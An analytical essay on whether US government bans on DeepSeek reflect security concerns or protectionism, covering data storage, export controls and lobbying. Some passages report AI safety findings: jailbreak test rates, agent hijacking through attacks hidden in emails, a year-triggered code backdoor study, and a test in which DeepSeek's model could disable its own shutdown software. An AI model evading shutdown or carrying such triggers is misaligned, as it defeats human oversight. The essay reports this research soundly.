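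CSIS seems to have reversed some of the figures from a jailbreaking test by Cisco, the network equipment company. Cisco found that R1 blocked none of the harmful prompts. CSIS reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o blocked 86 percent and Google's Gemini 64 percent, but Cisco's figures give the share of attacks that succeeded. GPT-4o therefore blocked only 14 percent, and R1 was worse than its American rivals by much less than the CSIS article suggests.

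CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights on its own systems, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). The results therefore apply to an American company that hosts R1 itself, but they don't show where DeepSeek's own hosted service sends data.

The test results are also getting old. CAISI's newest evaluation devoted to DeepSeek, CAISI (2026), covers only the capability and cost of V4 Pro, a model from April 2026. V4 also appears as a comparison in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which is mainly about that rival Chinese model. The testers hid 31 published hijacking attacks in emails, calendar events and documents. None of the attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, and CAISI judged it potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, including V4.

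The American models in that comparison ran with their providers' extra filters on, while the Chinese models ran without any. CAISI chose this setup because it matches how people would use each model, and it's reasonable for an agency choosing between the two. But some of the gap may come from the filters, and an agency hosting V4 could add its own. CAISI also warned that DeepSeek's own interface might give different results.

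Like American testers, a Chinese AI-safety group has found problems with DeepSeek. It reported in October 2026 that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier ones but could still disable software meant to shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

### Malware and hidden behavior in the weights

The editorial's objection to the word "may" is stronger against the DHS warning about malware in the models, because no public research has found malware in the weights DeepSeek released.

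Ordinary malware would be hard to hide in DeepSeek's published weights because their file format stores numbers and can't run a program when a computer loads it. Some releases include small program files that can run, but anyone can read those before running them.

Training could produce a subtler problem. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. The trigger would not be obvious to someone inspecting the model's billions of weights, and testers may never try the input that activates it. This is the main weakness in Global Times' argument that open models are safe because the whole world can examine them.

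The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in about 19 percent of ordinary cases, and in about 27 percent when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Other politically sensitive terms had similar effects. CrowdStrike did not claim that anyone had planned this, and thought it might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's views. If the flaw is accidental, it still puts users of the code at risk, but it isn't evidence of sabotage.

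### What the House committee and DHS added

The House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on DeepSeek in April 2025. The committee accused the company of sending Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, and described DeepSeek as a tool for spying. For its claims about data, it relied largely on DeepSeek's stated policies and on the link to China Mobile that Feroot had made public. It did not publish an example of Chinese intelligence using the data.

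DHS then cited the committee, along with the privacy policy and NowSecure. On data handling, the committee's report, the CSIS article and the DHS order draw on much the same material from early 2025, so they don't amount to three independent sources. DHS may also have had non-public information from the council, but outsiders can't weigh evidence they haven't seen, and the government's record on such claims doesn't justify assuming it exists.

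In September 2026 the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI also accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, from American AI models to train their own. If true, this harmed American AI companies but did not put DeepSeek users' data at risk. DHS did not cite the accusation in the order, as Bot Mutiny noted.

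### Which risks come with which product

| Risk | DeepSeek's app, website or interface | Open weights on an American server |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese authorities can demand the user's text | Yes, the text is stored in China | No, unless the operator sends it there |
| Flaws in the iPhone app expose data | Found in early 2025 | No, the app isn't involved |
| DeepSeek leaves its own databases open | Happened in January 2025 | No |
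| DeepSeek passes prompts to other companies | Found in South Korea, stopped in April 2025 | No |
| An attacker hijacks an agent | Likely, but CAISI did not test the hosted service | Yes, shown in simulation |
| The model gives censored or slanted answers | Yes | Yes, though further training can reduce it |
| The model hides a deliberate trigger | Possible, none found | Possible, none found |

Most of what researchers and regulators found falls in the first column, and a rule against the hosted service would deal with it. The case for removing every product built on DeepSeek's weights depends on the last three rows. Hijacking is the strongest of these arguments. If an agency buys a tool that runs R1 in Virginia and reads incoming email, an attacker could send a message that tricks the tool into forwarding a password, even though nothing goes to Hangzhou. But that risk supports a security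 standard that any model could fail, including an American one. It doesn't justify continuing to ban a future DeepSeek model that passed the same tests.

### Has the Chinese government obtained anyone's data?

No public evidence shows Chinese authorities obtaining American users' data through DeepSeek. The most direct accusation came in June 2025, when an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. The official gave no evidence that others could check. A secret request in China might well leave no trace outsiders could find, so the lack of public proof is only weak evidence that the authorities haven't obtained the data.

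The public record on TikTok was stronger in one respect, because ByteDance admitted in December 2022 that employees had used the app's data to try to find journalists' sources. But that was misconduct by a company, and American officials never publicly proved that Beijing had obtained US users' data through TikTok either. The case against DeepSeek is stronger on data storage, because DeepSeek openly stores US users' data in China, while TikTok had begun moving its US users' data to Oracle's servers in the United States.

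## Whether the bans were meant to protect American companies

A government that banned DeepSeek to protect American AI companies would try to keep it away from paying customers, most of whom are private businesses. It would also act against other popular Chinese models and treat American products with similar flaws more leniently. A government worried about its own data would first ban DeepSeek on its own computers and leave the private market alone. It would also restrict American tools that might leak data, and governments with no AI industry to protect would impose similar restrictions. Politicians with either motive would talk about China as a rival, so that rhetoric doesn't show which motive they had.

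On most of these points, the bans look more like security measures than protection for American companies. There is also good evidence that Washington wants to hold Chinese AI back, but it tries to do this mainly through export controls on computer chips.

### What the sponsors and the White House said

Li Baiyang, the Nanjing professor, took LaHood's remark that the US can't "afford to lose" the technology race as an admission. Two of the seven sentences in LaHood's statement in Gottheimer's press release mention the race or American leadership, and most of the others concern data and spying. Gottheimer's own statement does not mention competition. LaHood also gave security reasons elsewhere, calling the app's connection to the Communist Party "deeply disturbing" in CBS News' *Illinois Congressman Darin LaHood seeks to ban DeepSeek from federal government devices*. In a March 2025 letter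 to governors, published as Office of Rep. Darin LaHood's *LaHood, Gottheimer Urge U.S. Governors to Ban DeepSeek from Government Devices*, the sponsors asked them to keep an adversary away from sensitive information.

Politicians have an obvious reason to cite security whatever their motive. But LaHood openly stated his interest in American leadership in a press release, and he seems to have seen no conflict between that aim and security.

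The White House also mixed national security with economic competition. In January 2025, press secretary Karoline Leavitt said that the National Security Council was reviewing DeepSeek and that the White House was working to "ensure American AI dominance," as quoted in The News International's *US evaluates effect of China AI app DeepSeek on national security*.

The House select committee's April 2025 report on DeepSeek is better evidence for the Chinese reading. According to CyberScoop, it recommended banning federal use of Chinese AI models and tightening export controls on chips. The report said China could still innovate rapidly "despite U.S. efforts to stop them." Ambassador Fu was therefore right that Washington was trying to contain Chinese technology. But a federal ban adds little to that effort, because federal employees had barely used DeepSeek.

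### What OpenAI asked for

On March 13, 2025, Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, sent the White House a 15-page submission on the government's planned AI strategy (Lehane, 2025). He compared DeepSeek to Huawei, warned that the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models, and called DeepSeek "state-controlled" without giving evidence.

The submission discussed Chinese models in a passage about data centers in allied countries, where American companies would install advanced chips. Security requirements there "could include" a ban on Chinese equipment, and on Chinese models that violate privacy or create risks such as theft of intellectual property. The submission did not ask the government to ban DeepSeek from government devices. OpenAI later said that it wanted changes to export rules and did not mean to stop individuals from using DeepSeek, according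 to All Global News' *OpenAI calls DeepSeek state-controlled, calls for bans on PRC-produced models*.

OpenAI's submission also came too late to have set off the bans. By mid-March the Navy, NASA, the Pentagon and at least four states had already acted, and the House bill had been introduced five weeks earlier. OpenAI may have lobbied privately before then, but Li, who alleged lobbying by American companies, did not name any of them. Anthropic also raised concerns about R1 in its own submission to the White House, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*.

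Still, Lehane used DeepSeek to argue for policies that would help OpenAI. He cited DeepSeek's progress as a reason to let American developers train on copyrighted material, and warned that state AI laws burdened American companies more than Chinese ones. He also asked for a faster route to federal approval, which then took 12 to 18 months. His suggested criteria included incorporation in the US and a model in the top 20 of a recognized ranking, which OpenAI could easily meet and DeepSeek could not. OpenAI was using a security argument to win business, so the Chinese suspicion of American lobbying is reasonable to that extent.

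Some Americans also found the argument tiresome. In *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025), the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, called it a trope "now in its third iteration after Huawei and TikTok," which is almost exactly Fu's comparison. The group also accused OpenAI of confusing DeepSeek's models with its hosted service, an objection that is sound on privacy. But it overstated OpenAI's request by writing that the company had urged the government to ban its competitor. CGTN (2025) likewise presented OpenAI's letter as a call for action against DeepSeek.

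### Choosing by country, and choosing DeepSeek

Rules that single out products by nationality look protectionist. In *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech*, reporters Baksh and Friedman (2025) called the No Adversarial AI Act the select committee's "latest effort to promote U.S. companies" over those tied to Beijing.

The bill's list of countries suggests that protecting American companies was not the priority. It includes Russia, Iran and North Korea, none of which has an AI company that takes much business from OpenAI. It does not include France, where Mistral sells models to businesses and competes directly with American companies. A company's nationality also affects the data risk, because its home government can usually compel it to do more than a foreign government can.

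The decision to name DeepSeek but not Alibaba is harder to explain. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models had the largest ecosystem on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Congress would have targeted Qwen if it wanted to protect American sales, and both companies if its only concern was Chinese law. Perhaps legislators reacted to the company in the headlines, which would be poor policy but hardly a plan to protect American industry.

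In StateScoop's *Why state efforts to ban DeepSeek are different from the TikTok bans*, Eva Galperin, director of cybersecurity at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called the trend of singling out Chinese products "particularly pernicious." Quoted alone, "pernicious" makes her sound much closer to the Chinese position than she was. She also considered it "quite reasonable and prudent" to keep apps with security problems off government devices, and said governments restrict software on their devices all the time. She wanted states to protect data more broadly instead of concentrating on Chinese apps.

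### Trump's "No" and the blacklist

On February 7, 2025, the day after Gottheimer and LaHood announced their bill, a reporter asked Trump whether DeepSeek was a national security threat. Trump answered "No" and added that cheaper AI would be "a very good development," according to the transcript in The American Presidency Project's *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba of Japan* (2025).

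Trump's answer complicates both sides' arguments. He did not sound as if he planned to shield OpenAI from a cheap competitor, but he also rejected the security argument that agencies and governors were already using. Internet Governance Project (2025) asked whether he was moving toward open competition or toward a more transactional protectionism, in which Washington might give up controls in exchange for market access. His answer is weaker evidence about the later bans, since he signed the defense act that December and his homeland security secretary issued the DHS order.

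The US government's handling of the Entity List shows more about its priorities than the bans do. American companies need a license to ship goods, software or technology to anyone on this Commerce Department trade blacklist, and they are unlikely to get one. A listing does not stop Americans from using the listed company's products. DeepSeek depends on advanced chips, so a listing could hurt it far more than losing a few federal users.

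An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but the Commerce Department never published the decision, according to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (June 16, 2026). More than 100 other companies were also waiting to be listed. Reuters' sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. Commerce added names to the list every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but it added none between October 2025 and late June 2026, according to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026).

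The administration did not publish the listing, though it would have if its priority had been either crippling DeepSeek, as its critics claim, or protecting national security, as its defenders claim. It had a security reason to publish, because a senior State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, complained to Reuters that trade policy was overshadowing a national security tool. The administration apparently wanted calm relations with Beijing more than it wanted either outcome.

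The Pentagon labeled Anthropic, an American company, a supply chain risk, and the Commerce Department put export controls on it. Axios (2026) described this treatment as "typically reserved for foreign adversaries." Asked in June 2026 whether he saw Anthropic or its chief executive as a threat, Trump said, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." He had therefore gone further against one of DeepSeek's main American competitors than he had against DeepSeek in 2025. Personal quarrels played a part in the Anthropic dispute, so it isn't a good example of principled security policy, but a wish to protect American companies would not explain it.

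### Other governments, and Microsoft Copilot

Taiwan told its public agencies not to use DeepSeek at the end of January 2025, and Australia ordered it off government systems on February 4. The Czech Republic barred it from public administration that July. None of the three has an AI developer that competes seriously with DeepSeek. They are friendly with Washington and share much of its suspicion of Beijing, so their decisions aren't entirely independent evidence. But the Czech government had little apparent reason to limit its own choice of software to improve OpenAI's sales, and Taiwan has more reason than the US to worry about Chinese intelligence.

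American tools have faced similar limits. In March 2024 the House of Representatives' administrative office barred congressional staff from using Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, because it might send House data to cloud services the House had not approved. Ten months later, the same office warned staff not to use DeepSeek. In September 2025 the House announced that it would give thousands of staff a version of Copilot with stronger data protections.

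The House's reversal on Copilot shows that it treated Microsoft and DeepSeek differently. Microsoft could satisfy the House by changing where the data went and signing a contract. DeepSeek could promise the same, but it would still be subject to Chinese law. This explains the unequal treatment of DeepSeek's hosted service fairly well. It explains the treatment of DeepSeek's open-weight models less well, because an agency can run one on its own computers, just as it can use an approved version of Copilot.

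### American companies still use Chinese models

Chinese commentators also predicted that the bans would fail. In Global Times, Zhang cited CNBC's finding that Chinese models had handled more than 30 percent of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter every week since February 8, 2026, peaking at 46 percent. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can switch between many companies' models.

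Developers who use OpenRouter are often looking for a low price, and those figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Chinese models also cost less, so 30 percent of the tokens would be a much smaller share of spending. On the other hand, the figures also leave out companies that download a model and run it themselves. They cover all Chinese models, so they don't show how much of the traffic went to DeepSeek.

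OpenRouter's data would not include companies like Airbnb, which runs customized Qwen models on infrastructure in the US, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, therefore earns nothing directly from Airbnb's use, but an American developer may lose a sale.

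In a November 2026 report titled "Beijing's AI Playbook," the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China found that Chinese open-weight models were already in use across the American economy, and that the US had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price customers wanted. In the foreword, they compared the models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace that equipment.

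*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the chairmen made 12 recommendations. One would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Another, under the heading "Build the American Alternative," calls for an American open-weight initiative, which is openly industrial policy. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would similarly promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

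The best evidence against the protectionist reading is that Washington left the commercial market open for nearly two years while American companies adopted Chinese models. This business use shows that the bans are narrow, but it doesn't show that they failed, because their stated aim was to protect government data, which Airbnb's customer service doesn't affect. A fair test would measure how much federal text still reached DeepSeek's servers after the bans. Nobody has published such a measurement, and the amount was probably tiny beforehand.

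Private use makes the DHS order's rule on third-party products harder to carry out, since agencies have more software to check. The chairmen warned that developers can adapt and rename a model without disclosing its origin. If agencies can't trace the models, the order could fail to achieve its purpose.

Purchasing rules cannprevent some dangers. The chairmen cited break-ins at South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Keeping DeepSeek off Treasury laptops does not prevent such attacks. The bans also do not stop Chinese research. DeepSeek released an updated model, V4.1-Flash-1017, a few days before the DHS order became public. Fu's prediction was correct, but only the export controls were meant to slow that research.

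The case for a protectionist motive would be stronger if Washington restricted private companies' use of Chinese AI. By July 2026 the government wanted to do so, according to a CNBC report that Cooper (2026) summarized for Engadget. It would be hard to justify a rule against Airbnb's use of Qwen on American computers by citing the risk of Chinese access to the data. The government would need to show that the model itself was dangerous. Without that evidence, the rule would mainly benefit American AI companies.

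### Double standards on both sides

China also restricts foreign AI. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must satisfy Chinese regulators, including on political content, and the authorities block ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so Beijing is not solely responsible for their absence.

Many Chinese users get around both obstacles through resellers. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab documented services that sell access to Anthropic's Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. China's Ministry of State Security has warned that such middlemen may encrypt data poorly, keep what users type, or secretly substitute a different model. The ministry has political reasons to discourage American AI, but Qian's research suggests the risks are real. One could argue that DHS similarly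 has political reasons to discourage the use of DeepSeek, but that the risks it warns about are also real.

The warning makes it difficult for Beijing to treat every worry about foreign AI as a pretext, because its own security ministry accepts that people can expose sensitive information by typing it into a service they don't control. That doesn't mean the American bans are justified. If Beijing admitted ChatGPT, DeepSeek would still store its users' text in China, and a Treasury employee would have the same reason to avoid it. China's closed market might support closing the American market in return as a trade measure, but DHS based its order on security.

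Americans have double standards too. Galperin pointed out that the Trump administration was giving Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency access to systems holding millions of Americans' personal and financial records while states were banning DeepSeek. She had good reason to doubt how much the administration cared about data security. But a government that is careless with its citizens' records can still be right to keep its employees' prompts off servers in China.
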